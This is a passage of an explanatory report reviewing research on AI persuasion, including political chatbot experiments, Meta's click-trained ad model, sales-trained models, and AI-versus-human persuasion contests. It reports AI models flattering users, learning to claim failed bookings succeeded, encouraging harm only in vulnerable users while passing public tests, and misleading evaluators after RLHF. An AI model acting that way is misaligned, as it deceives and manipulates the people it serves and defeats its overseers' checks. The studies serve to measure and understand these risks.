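The researchers measured a model's size by the computing power used in its initial training. To isolate the effect of size, they gave the same training in conversation to ten open models, which anyone can download and modify. The smallest moved opinion by 1.2 points, which could have been chance, and the largest by 8.7. Each tenfold increase in computing power added 1.8 points among these models and 1.6 among all the models tested.

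Among models that companies had already prepared for release, size predicted persuasiveness poorly. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points, while Grok-3, with an estimated twelve times the computing power, moved it by 9.1. The two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points, although the researchers believe they were the same size. That difference is larger than the 3.2-point gain the researchers predicted from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

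A difference in post-training is the most likely explanation, but OpenAI hasn't published enough for outsiders to say which change was responsible. Nothing in the experiment suggests that the company was trying to increase persuasiveness. All of these models date from May 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures come from systems well behind those now on sale.

### Training for persuasion

Hackenburg and colleagues then tried two ways of making models more persuasive. They first trained open models to imitate more than 9,000 conversations in which people had been persuaded more than their initial opinions and backgrounds would predict. This raised persuasiveness by only 0.3 points, which could have been chance.

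The second method used a reward model. The team trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations, cutting each one off at various points and having the reward model predict how far the person would have moved by the end. In a new conversation, the chatbot then drafted at least twelve replies at every turn, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. If h is the conversation so far and r₁ to r₁₂ are the drafts, the system chose

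reply = the rᵢ with the highest R(h, rᵢ)

where R is the reward model's score. Suppose a commuter objects that a pair of headphones is heavy. One draft might apologise for the weight, another might compare it with rival pairs, and a third might change the subject to battery life. The system would send whichever draft resembled replies that had worked on earlier customers. The chatbot itself learns nothing from this. Developers more often use reward models to change the chatbot, and the experiment didn't test how persuasive that would make it.

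The method worked well on open models. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, it raised the effect of a small version of Meta's Llama from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A model of that size can run on a laptop, so an organisation could build a persuasive chatbot without a leading developer's resources, provided it had a large collection of past conversations and a record of how each one turned out.

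Commercial models gained much less from this method, and nothing in one of the two studies that tried it on them. Their drafts may have been too similar for the choice to matter. The researchers also had the reward model choose among drafts written under the same instructions, and they think it would have done better with more varied drafts.

### Instructions, personal data and facts

Changing a chatbot's instructions is much easier than retraining it. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave each chatbot one of eight sets of instructions. The most effective set, which told the chatbot to supply facts and evidence, moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques with a good reputation among political scientists did worse than the plain instruction: deep canvassing, in which the persuader first draws out the other person's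 views, and moral reframing, which ties the argument to the listener's values. Both may work better when a human uses them.

Giving chatbots personal information about participants made them only slightly more persuasive. Some chatbots received the participant's initial score and written explanation, and later versions also used details such as age, education and party. The average gain was 0.4 points, and no method added more than 1. Hackenburg and Margetts also found no significant advantage for messages that GPT-4 had tailored to individual readers (*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, 2024). However, Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Matz and co-workers in which messages matched to a reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than generic ones.

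Personal data added little in this experiment, but it may add more in shopping. The same argument for a railway probably suits most people, while the right argument for a pair of headphones depends on the buyer's budget and phone. The experiment also measured only the value of knowing more at the start, because the chatbots without personal data could still respond to what participants told them during the conversation.

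Factual claims seem to have driven much of the persuasion. The researchers counted the checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Across the eight sets of instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Information density accounted for 44 percent of the explainable differences in persuasion between all the conditions tested, and 75 percent among models that developers had prepared for release.

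That doesn't prove that the claims themselves persuaded people. The researchers randomly assigned the instructions but not the number of claims, and an instruction to use evidence may also make a chatbot sound more confident or write more. The correlation between the number of claims and persuasion across instructions was 0.77, but there were only eight sets of instructions to compare, so the plausible range was 0.09 to 0.99.

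### The cost in accuracy

The changes that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A language model with web search rated the accuracy of all 466,769 claims from 0 to 100, and its ratings agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages. The researchers counted claims rated above 50 as accurate, and 81 percent of the claims met that threshold.

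However, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o's share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 percent when it was told to use facts. That version was also about 13 percentage points less accurate than its less persuasive predecessor. The reward model reduced accuracy in open models by about 2 points. Imitation training, which hadn't made the models more persuasive, improved their accuracy by about 5 points.

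False claims seem to be a by-product of making a chatbot persuasive rather than the cause of its persuasiveness. One large Llama model became no more persuasive when told to make up information, though this is weak evidence because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. In a second analysis, among conditions with the same number of claims, those with more false ones were not more persuasive. A model that has to produce 25 facts in a few minutes may run out of ones it knows. If so, an assistant rewarded for selling could become less truthful without anyone telling it to lie.

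Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated what would happen if someone combined the best model, instructions, training and personal data. They used a statistical model to find the 500 conversations with the most promising combinations, then checked how far those participants' views had moved. The average effect was 15.9 points, and 26.1 among people who had initially disagreed. In these conversations, 30 percent of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent in the average conversation.

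### Three elections

In the same month, *Nature* published *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025). Before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, they randomly assigned voters to talk with a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates. Participants rated their preference between the two on a scale from 0 to 100. In the American experiment, which had more than 2,000 participants, about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, according to Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*.

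Lin and colleagues also asked participants how they would vote if the election were held that day. The table compares the answers of people who talked to a candidate's chatbot with those of people who talked to the rival's. The Canadian and Polish figures are for chatbots that were allowed to use facts.

| Candidate | Extra share who would vote for the candidate |
|---|---|
| Kamala Harris, United States | 3.1 percentage points |
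| Donald Trump, United States | 2.2 |
| Mark Carney, Canada | 8.4 |
| Pierre Poilievre, Canada | 9.8 |
| Rafał Trzaskowski, Poland | 9.5 |
| Karol Nawrocki, Poland | 6.3 |

These differences combine the effects of two chatbots arguing for opposing candidates. Compared with their earlier answers, people who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot became only 2.1 percentage points more likely to choose Harris. The American effects may have been smaller because voters already knew a lot about both candidates. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which voters were easier to persuade about less familiar candidates. If products work the same way, an assistant would have more influence over the choice between two unfamiliar brands than between two famous ones.

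The election experiments also tested the role of facts by telling some chatbots to avoid them. In Canada, support for Poilievre rose by 7.2 percentage points after a normal conversation but by only 2.5 after one without facts. The same restriction made no significant difference to stated votes for Carney or for either Polish candidate. Facts evidently help in some cases, but the evidence on this measure is less consistent than the *Science* results suggest.

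According to a summary on Fabio Giglietto's website, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* found that about a third of the persuasive effect remained more than a month later, and that the effects were larger than those typical of political advertising. Vargiu and Nai, quoted in Nature Asia (2025), note that the chatbots spread inaccuracies even when explicitly told to be truthful, and that these were worse when the chatbots supported right-wing positions.

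### What the experiments leave out

The participants in these experiments were paid for their attention. In the *Science* studies they earned their fee after two exchanges but averaged seven, so many must have found the conversation interesting. But they had already sat down to take a survey, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that people would keep up such demanding discussions in ordinary life, where the effects are probably smaller.

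Participants in the *Nature* experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them. The warning may have put them on guard or led some to give the answer they thought the researchers wanted. A shopper who asks an assistant for advice may get no such warning.

Each voter also heard from only one chatbot, with nobody arguing the other side, whereas voters in a real campaign hear from both sides and shoppers can read reviews or ask a friend. The DeepMind team stopped participants from leaving the browser window so that they couldn't discover that the campaign groups didn't exist. If two companies' assistants pushed rival headphones to the same commuter, their effects might largely cancel out, but none of these experiments measured that. Comparing a chatbot with a control conversation also doesn't show how it would fare against a skilled person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based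 dialogue* (2026) addresses that question.

Most of the topics studied are political, which is the biggest gap for anyone interested in sales. Research on other subjects has begun, including some on real purchases. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), an AI argued with people about physics, logic and probability, and those who rated themselves as more expert were no better at resisting it. People who enjoy effortful thinking did resist better, with persuasion falling by 3.9 percentage points for each standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) they scored higher on this trait. The researchers suggest that resisting required people to work through fluent arguments packed with information. If shopping is similar, the patience to question each claim would protect a buyer more than knowing a lot about headphones.

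## Training models on clicks, sales and approval

Advertising platforms record which ads people click, so they can learn what persuades people without recruiting survey participants. Meta, the owner of Facebook, used these records to train AdLlama, a language model that rewrites advertisers' text. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, all current or former Meta employees, describe the method and a large test of it in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

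### From clicks to a reward model

AdLlama is part of Text Generation, a tool in which an advertiser types an ad and receives several rewrites. The advertiser can edit them, ignore them or run up to five versions of the ad at once, and Meta's delivery system shows the best-performing versions more often. The tool's first model, launched in November 2023, was trained to imitate rewrites by a larger language model that followed instructions such as "make actionable" or "pose as a question". A second version was also trained to imitate rewrites by paid contractors, but neither version was trained on how readers responded.

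To train on readers' responses, the Meta team had to separate the effect of an ad's wording from everything else that attracts clicks. An ad for a restaurant may get more clicks than one for headphones because people are hungry. The team used data from an older tool that let advertisers test several handwritten versions of the same ad. It took pairs of ads with the same picture, title and target audience but different text, and marked the text with the higher click-through rate as the winner. Each text was in English, was 100 to 1,000 characters long and had at least 2,000 impressions. This produced about 7 million pairs.

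The team then trained a reward model to score each text. It used the Bradley–Terry formula, which converts two competitors' scores into the chance that the first beats the second:

P(text 1 beats text 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the scores, and the text with the higher click-through rate wins. Suppose the reward model scores "Hear your music, not the train" at 0.5 and "Noise-cancelling headphones, now in stock" at 0.1. The difference is 0.4, which gives the first text a 60 percent chance of winning. Its chance would be 50 percent if the scores were equal and 88 percent if its score were higher by 2.

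Training adjusts the scores so that the formula gives the actual winners the highest possible probability. If the first headphone text won, the gap between its score and the second's widens. If it lost, the gap shrinks by a larger amount, because the prediction was further off. The team also trained a model to predict each text's click-through rate directly, but it was worse at ranking similar texts.

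The reward model picked the winner in about 57 percent of the pairs held back for testing, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. Some of its errors are due to random variation in clicks. A text with a click-through rate of 3 percent gets about 60 clicks from 2,000 impressions, and two equally good texts could easily differ by ten clicks. Meta's delivery system may also have shown the two texts to somewhat different people within the target audience, in which case the winner didn't always have the better wording.

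### Rewards and penalties

The last step was reinforcement learning, the same kind of score-based training that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT. The team started from the second imitation model, a version of Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It trained the model to turn an original ad x into a rewrite y that makes the following as large as possible on average:

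r(x, y) − β × drift − α × length(y)

The first term is the reward model's score. Drift measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the imitation model's. For a single rewrite, it is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new model's probability of writing it to the imitation model's. The average of this over the new model's rewrites is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Length is the number of words or parts of words, and β and α set the weight of each penalty.

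With invented values of β = 0.1 and α = 0.01, a 40-word rewrite that scores 0.9 and has become four times as likely gets a total of 0.9 − 0.14 − 0.40 = 0.36. A 25-word rewrite that scores 0.8 and is as likely as before gets 0.8 − 0 − 0.25 = 0.55. Training would favour the shorter rewrite despite its lower score.

The team added the length penalty because the model tended to write overly long ads. The drift penalty discourages odd text that scores well, but with continued training, the scores kept rising while the text became irrelevant or repetitive. The team had to choose a version from before the decline, using a small number of human judgments and a second reward model trained on different data.

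### The test on Facebook

From 16 February to 25 April 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 advertisers in the United States either AdLlama or the second imitation model. The click-through rate was about 3.3 percent for advertisers with AdLlama and 3.1 percent for the others, a difference of two clicks per thousand impressions. This is a relative gain of 6.7 percent (p = 0.0296, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 3 percent of the time).

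The reported standard error is compatible with a gain of anywhere from less than 1 percent to about 13 percent. Jiang and colleagues obtained the 6.7 percent figure after adjusting for advertisers' past results and other characteristics. Dividing all clicks by all impressions gives click-through rates of 3.04 percent for the imitation model and 3.44 percent for AdLlama, a gain of 13 percent.

Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5 percent more ad variations (an average of 19.9, compared with 16.8), but not more ads. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions. The added variations may also explain some of the extra clicks, because the delivery system had more versions to choose from. But the click-through rate covered all of an advertiser's new direct-response ads, including any without AI text, so the effect on the ads AdLlama wrote may have been larger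 than the measured effect.

The test can't show whether AdLlama increased sales. Meta's team calls clicks a proxy for purchases, which it considered too rare to train on. If a tenth of clicks end in a purchase, a text with 2,000 impressions and 60 clicks produces six sales, too few to tell a slightly better text from a lucky one. But more clicks don't guarantee more sales. If 31 clicks per thousand impressions become 33 while the share of clickers who buy falls from 10 to 9 percent, sales fall from 3.1 to just under 3. The team didn't report whether AdLlama's text was more or less accurate than the imitation model's.

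### From clicks to sales

Meta has since automated more of the work of advertising. In June 2026 it announced tools for which advertisers supply only context and guidance (Hale, *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools*, 2026). That month's releases included new ways to generate text and test ads (Hutchinson, *Meta launches advanced AI ad features*, 2026). By October, advertisers could also make versions of a video with different captions, sound, lengths or endings (MediaPost, *Meta Unveils Enhanced AI Business Assistant, Automated Ad Tools*, 2026). It is unclear whether Meta trains these newer tools on clicks, but every version an advertiser runs can add to Meta's record of what people click on.

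Other researchers have moved closer to training on sales. *RELATE* (2026) describes an ad-writing model whose reward includes the conversion rate, along with the quality and variety of the text. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026) uses a Bradley–Terry model, as Meta did to train AdLlama, but trains it on randomised experiments, which remove the doubt about whether two texts reached similar people. It uses the model to search for promising ads, then tests them on real audiences.

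A seller can also train a model by rewarding it for profit. In *Learning to Sell* (2026), a model with 30 billion parameters learned to bargain with simulated buyers over several products, and earned more for the seller than general-purpose models with over a trillion parameters. The general-purpose models tended to agree to low-margin deals early. This agreeableness may suit an assistant's users, but it reduced the seller's profit, because each early deal used up a buyer and a product that the seller might have matched more profitably.

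### Moloch's Bargain

Training a model to win customers may also make it less honest. El and Zou (2025) tested this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The title is their name for competitive success achieved by sacrificing safe and truthful behaviour.

In the sales experiment, each model wrote pairs of pitches for 1,024 electronic products from Amazon. El and Zou instructed it to stay true to the product description. Twenty simulated customers, played by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, read each pair, explained their thoughts and chose one pitch. El and Zou then trained the model to write more like the pitch that most customers chose. A second method, called text feedback, also trained the model to predict the customers' thoughts. Finally, the trained and untrained models competed on 1,024 new products. El and Zou repeated the procedure with campaign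 statements by political candidates and with social media posts about news stories.

"Moloch's Bargain" reports that a 6.3 percent increase in sales came with 14.0 percent more deceptive marketing in the sales task. In the election task, a 4.9 percent gain in vote share came with 22.3 percent more disinformation and 12.5 percent more populist rhetoric. In the social media task, a 7.5 percent rise in engagement came with 188.6 percent more disinformation and 16.3 percent more encouragement of harmful behaviour.

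The gains in sales, votes and engagement are higher win rates against a competitor, not increases in the totals. Every simulated customer had to buy from one of two sellers pitching the same product, so equally good models would each win 50 percent of the time. The trained Llama won 56.3 percent, so its gain is the 6.3 points above 50. Because nobody could decline to buy, the experiment shows that training can take customers from a rival, but not that it increases total sales.

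The increases in bad behaviour are relative to the starting rates, most of which were low. The table gives the share of texts with each problem before and after training with text feedback.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
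| Populist language in campaign statements | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Encouragement of unsafe acts in posts | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

The 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing is an increase from 2.3 to 2.6 percent of Llama's pitches, or about three more per thousand. The 6.3 percent gain came from a different training method, which raised misrepresentation by 5.7 percent. The election figures come from two models. Llama made the 4.9-point gain, but the increases in disinformation and populism come from a version of Qwen that gained only 2.4 points. The social media figures all come from Qwen, but Llama's posts contained less disinformation after training.

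### How solid the increase in deception is

El and Zou used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check whether each text had one of these problems. For sales, the check covered conduct that would probably count as unfair or deceptive under American consumer law. One pitch they classed as misrepresentation described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. For disinformation, the check covered only numbers that weren't in the source. It would catch a post that raised a bombing's death toll from 78 to 80, but it would miss false claims that contained no numbers, and it would flag true numbers taken from elsewhere.

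When El and Zou labelled 20 sales pitches by hand, GPT-4o agreed with them on 18. That is reasonable, but 20 pitches are too few to show much about rare errors. GPT-4o flagged about 23 of the untrained Llama's 1,024 pitches. If it wrongly flagged just one honest pitch in a hundred, about ten of those 23 would be false alarms.

El and Zou ran the judgments three times, and in two of the runs GPT-4o flagged the same share of Llama's pitches before and after text feedback. The whole 14.0 percent increase comes from the third. A repeat of the experiment, with simulated customers defined by age, sex, education, income and place of residence, gave stronger evidence. Llama's rate of misrepresentation rose from 2.4 to 3.6 percent, with an increase in every run. Misrepresentation also rose on average in all eight combinations of model, training method and audience. Training on simulated sales therefore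 probably made the pitches somewhat less honest, but the experiment doesn't establish by how much. Some other problems were less consistent. With the new audience, disinformation in campaign statements hardly changed on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly.

The simulated customers in the main experiment came from a collection of characters that included Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*, but on average their choices resembled those of real people. El and Zou showed 49 pairs of pitches to people recruited online, 38 of whom passed the attention checks. Those 38 chose the trained Llama's pitch 520 times out of 925, or 56.2 percent, compared with 55.9 percent in the simulation. They only said which pitch would make them more likely to buy, so the result concerns stated preferences. El and Zou also treated the 925 answers as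 independent, although each person gave about 25 of them, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

Unless GPT-4o missed a great many false claims, most of the trained model's advantage came from something other than deception, such as livelier writing. Text feedback made an extra 0.3 percent of Llama's pitches misleading. Even if each of these had turned a certain loss into a win, they would have added only 0.3 points to a gain of about 6. A seller could therefore probably remove the falsehoods and keep most of the advantage, but a seller that looked only at sales would have no reason to check for false claims.

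This kind of training also needs little computing power. One run took an hour or two on a single graphics processor. El and Zou tried the method on GPT-4o mini too, through OpenAI's paid training service. OpenAI's safeguards rejected the election material but allowed the sales material, and the resulting model won up to 58 percent of its sales contests.

### The GPT-4o update

Developers of AI assistants can also train on approval, which users give by pressing a thumbs-up button. OpenAI added these ratings to the rewards for the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025 because it flattered users. The ratings and other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

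OpenAI's checks before release failed for a related reason. The update did well on the company's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and decided to trust the users. It had measured their response partly by thumbs-up ratings, the same signal used in training, so the trial was poorly suited to detecting a model that had learned to seek approval.

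OpenAI first limited the damage by changing the model's written instructions, then restored the earlier version. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which attributes the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback. The company promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to block releases over concerns about behaviour even when user trials look good. Experts told Fortune (2025) that flattery was an industry-wide problem with no easy fix. ChatGPT carried no ads in April 2025, so the flattery did not come from pressure to please advertisers.

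### Models that learn whom to manipulate

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found that training a model on ratings could teach it much worse ways to win approval than flattery. They had a small Llama model talk to simulated users, who rated its replies. They then trained the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations and repeated the process with the new version.

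In one scenario, a user asked for help booking a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave poor ratings when the chatbot admitted the error. After training, the chatbot often told users that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In another scenario, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or steal, because those users rated encouragement highly.

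Williams and colleagues then made only 2 percent of users in the second scenario responsive to harmful encouragement, while the rest rated sound advice higher. The model learned to identify the vulnerable users from details of their backgrounds, and encouraged harmful behaviour only in them. This would barely change an average over all users. On public tests for flattery and toxicity, the model scored no differently from the original.

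Safeguards helped only partly. Mixing safety examples into the training data had little effect, even when they made up three quarters of it. The researchers also had GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. In the booking scenario, this stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model then steered more users away from booking, which was harder to detect.

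These experiments used no real people, and the researchers chose scenarios in which harmful replies could earn the best ratings. The experiments show that a model can learn to find and exploit a weakness in the ratings, but they don't show how common such weaknesses are among real users. Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority of exploitable users is enough, which is plausible for a product with hundreds of millions of users. The researchers also found similar behaviour in larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters. A shopping assistant trained on purchases could likewise learn which customers give in to false urgency and use it only on them.

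### Why a proxy can reward deception

Clicks, simulated purchases and thumbs-up ratings are proxies, measurable stand-ins for what a developer wants, such as satisfied customers. Training on a proxy can produce deception nobody asked for if false text sometimes scores higher than true text, the model sometimes writes false text, and nothing else in the reward penalizes it. The second condition is easy to meet because models make mistakes and, as *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) points out, can also learn manipulation from novels and other writing.

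Suppose a pair of headphones has a battery life of 20 hours, and one rewrite in a hundred mistakenly lists 40. The reward model doesn't have the true figure. It has learned from honest ads that long battery life attracts clicks, so it scores the false version 0.2 higher than an otherwise identical true one. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts that the false version would be preferred in 55 percent of comparisons between the two.

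If training fully maximised an objective like AdLlama's, texts of equal length would end up with probabilities that follow

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

With β = 0.1, an extra 0.2 in score multiplies the odds of the false version by e², or about 7.4, which raises its share of rewrites from 1 percent to about 7 percent. A larger β would reduce the increase, but the model would also learn less about good writing, because the drift penalty applies to better phrasing as well as to false claims.

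Training also favours texts that the reward model overrates. A text's score is its true value plus the reward model's error. If value and error are independent and follow bell curves with the same spread and an average of zero, a text that scores 2 has a true value of only 1 on average. The harder a developer trains for high scores, the more error it selects along with the value. This is probably why AdLlama's scores kept rising after its text had started to deteriorate.

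Advertising researchers ran into the problem before the current generation of chatbots. They have trained models on predicted clicks since at least 2019 (Murakami, Hoshino and Zhang, 2023, *Natural Language Generation for Advertising*). One team found its model made significantly more unfounded claims unless the reward penalised attractive phrases such as "free shipping" and "official site" when they weren't justified. The reward model that Hackenburg and colleagues used for political persuasion also made open models slightly less accurate.

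*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared models trained on an imperfect proxy for correctness with models rewarded only for correct answers to questions or for programs that passed every test. The models trained on the proxy learned to persuade human evaluators that wrong answers were right. The second method had fewer side effects. Because its reward did not depend on persuading anyone, the question-answering model's explanations were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often said they were unsure.

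A seller has no perfect reward of this kind, but lift is a better proxy than clicks because it counts only the sales that an ad caused. However, a sale won by a false claim about battery life adds as much to lift as an honest sale, unless the seller subtracts returns and complaints.

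## AI compared with human persuaders

The largest direct comparison of AI and human persuaders is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and elsewhere released in June 2026 and revised in November. Its four experiments took place between October 2025 and May 2026 and covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

### The expert contests

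Like the *Science* studies, the first three experiments measured opinions before and after a conversation, but on ten British policy proposals. Participants discussed a proposal in writing with a human or an AI, without being told which. A control group chatted with GPT-4o about something non-political. The AI persuaders, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were instructed to use the fact-heavy strategy that had worked best in the earlier studies.

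The researchers first recruited 132 ordinary participants from Prolific as human persuaders. To find better ones, they held a four-round tournament among 1,154 people and invited roughly the top tenth. They then recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the ten proposals they expected to argue best. The last group came from a British fundraising firm, where the typical canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations with the public.

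The table gives each group's effect in points on the opinion scale, compared with the control group.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Hourly pay | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary participants | None | £12 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | 13 earlier conversations | £24 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8 hours of research, 5 practice conversations | £30 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
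| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | 8 more hours with a coaching tool | £30 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Proposals a week in advance | £140 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Everyone except the ordinary participants also competed for prizes of £250 to £1,000. Tournament winners and debaters earned a further bonus based on how close they came to the AI's results, which averaged £8 to £10 per conversation. The AI moved opinion by about 13 points overall, and by slightly more in the experiment with the coached debaters.

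No individual clearly beat the AI. The highest individual estimate was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, compared with 13.9 for the AI in the same two experiments. But each person held only about 13 conversations, so the researchers' model pulled individual estimates towards the group average, and a rare exceptional persuader could have gone undetected. The AI also won over more opponents. Of the people who initially opposed the proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human.

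### Why the AI won

The debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds on each, while the AI wrote 294 words and replied in under a second. To find out whether these differences explained the AI's lead, the researchers tried to improve the debaters and to slow down the AI.

The coaching tool let the debaters chat with the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written at any point. After eight hours with it, their messages were 19 percent longer and made 54 percent more checkable claims. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 points, which could have been due to chance.

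The slowed-down AI had a target of 51 words per message and took an average of 92 seconds to reply. It tied with the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points and a plausible range of about 1.7 points either way. It made 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. People's ratings of the strength of its arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, nearly twice as much as their ratings of enjoyment or of feeling understood.

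This is good evidence that the AI won by supplying more information faster, but the test changed length and speed together, so it can't show which mattered more. A long, instant reply may also leave people less time to think of objections. The conditions behind the tie weren't quite equal. Conversations with the slowed-down AI averaged 6.4 exchanges, against 4.7 with the coached debaters, so the AI still wrote about 350 words to the debaters' 280. The chat software also stopped the debaters from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply, both of which a salesperson could do.

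An AI has less of an advantage when everyone uses the same arguments. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, tried to move 838 Americans towards the middle of a scale on immigration. Some chatted with GPT-4o, some with a person who could earn $1 for persuading them, and some read a list of arguments. The AI and the human persuaders had the same list. All three methods reduced polarisation by roughly 10 percentage points, with no significant difference between them. But with fewer than 300 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a difference of a few points.

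### Donations to a real charity

The fourth of the 2026 experiments measured how much of a £1 bonus people donated to Save the Children after a conversation. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. They again earned £140 an hour. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

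People who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more on average than a control group that had a non-political chat, while those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. The researchers' claim that the AI was more than three times as effective is based on these two increases, not the total amounts given. If the control group had given 40 pence on average, for example, the AI group would have given about 61 pence and the canvasser group about 47, a difference of about 30 percent.

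The 14.7-pence gap between the AI and the canvassers is also more certain than the ratio. The canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, partly because the control group had only 341 people. The share of people who gave was 6 percentage points higher with the AI, and its donors gave 12.9 pence more on average. But a pound just received from a researcher is probably easier to give away than one already in the bank.

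Most of these effects faded. In September 2026 the researchers contacted everyone again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the proposals again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect on their ratings had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. People from the donation experiment received another £1 bonus about four and a half months after the first, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they donated.

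### What written contests leave out

All these conversations took place in writing between strangers. In person, a canvasser can use tone of voice and facial expression, and many people find it harder to walk away from someone than to close a chat window. It isn't clear how much more persuasive this makes a canvasser. The researchers cite studies in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text, and in which attentive listening added nothing to the effect of a video conversation.

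An existing relationship may matter more. Messages from friends can be unusually effective, and a customer who has bought from the same person for ten years has reasons to trust them that a stranger can't provide in a 14-minute chat. The researchers also tested no experienced salespeople or negotiators, so the results apply more to arguing for a policy than to closing a sale.

### Paid persuaders in a quiz

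*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) used a quiz, which can show whether people end up better or worse informed. A contest over opinions on a policy proposal can't show this, because the proposal has no correct answer. Other researchers often cite the study under the name of Schoenegger, another of its lead authors.

In the main experiment, 888 people answered ten questions with two options each. Some worked alone, while others chatted with a partner who was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. The partner was either the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of 354 people. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the option they were promoting. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

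| Partner | Partner argued for the right answer | Partner argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% |

Claude was better than the paid humans both at helping people and at misleading them. When it argued for the wrong answer, it caused about 15 extra mistakes per hundred questions, roughly twice as many as the humans did. Most people still resisted its false arguments.

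At the first question, quiz takers followed Claude about 13 percentage points more often than they followed humans, but this lead fell by about a point with each further question. The decline came mostly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. Once quiz takers had confidently rejected one of Claude's false arguments, they followed it 60.5 percent of the time, compared with 72.6 percent otherwise. Confidently rejecting a human partner's false argument made no significant difference. If shoppers react the same way, an assistant they consult every day would lose influence each time they caught it in a false claim.

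A follow-up with DeepSeek v3 found no significant advantage over humans overall, though the model was more persuasive than humans when it argued for wrong answers. This comparison is weaker because it reused the human results from the first experiment. Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude persuaded people partly by sounding certain, since it used more words such as "completely" and "totally". In the 2026 contests, the AI used fewer such words than the humans and still won, which doesn't support certainty as a general explanation.

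### AI and human staff in online retail

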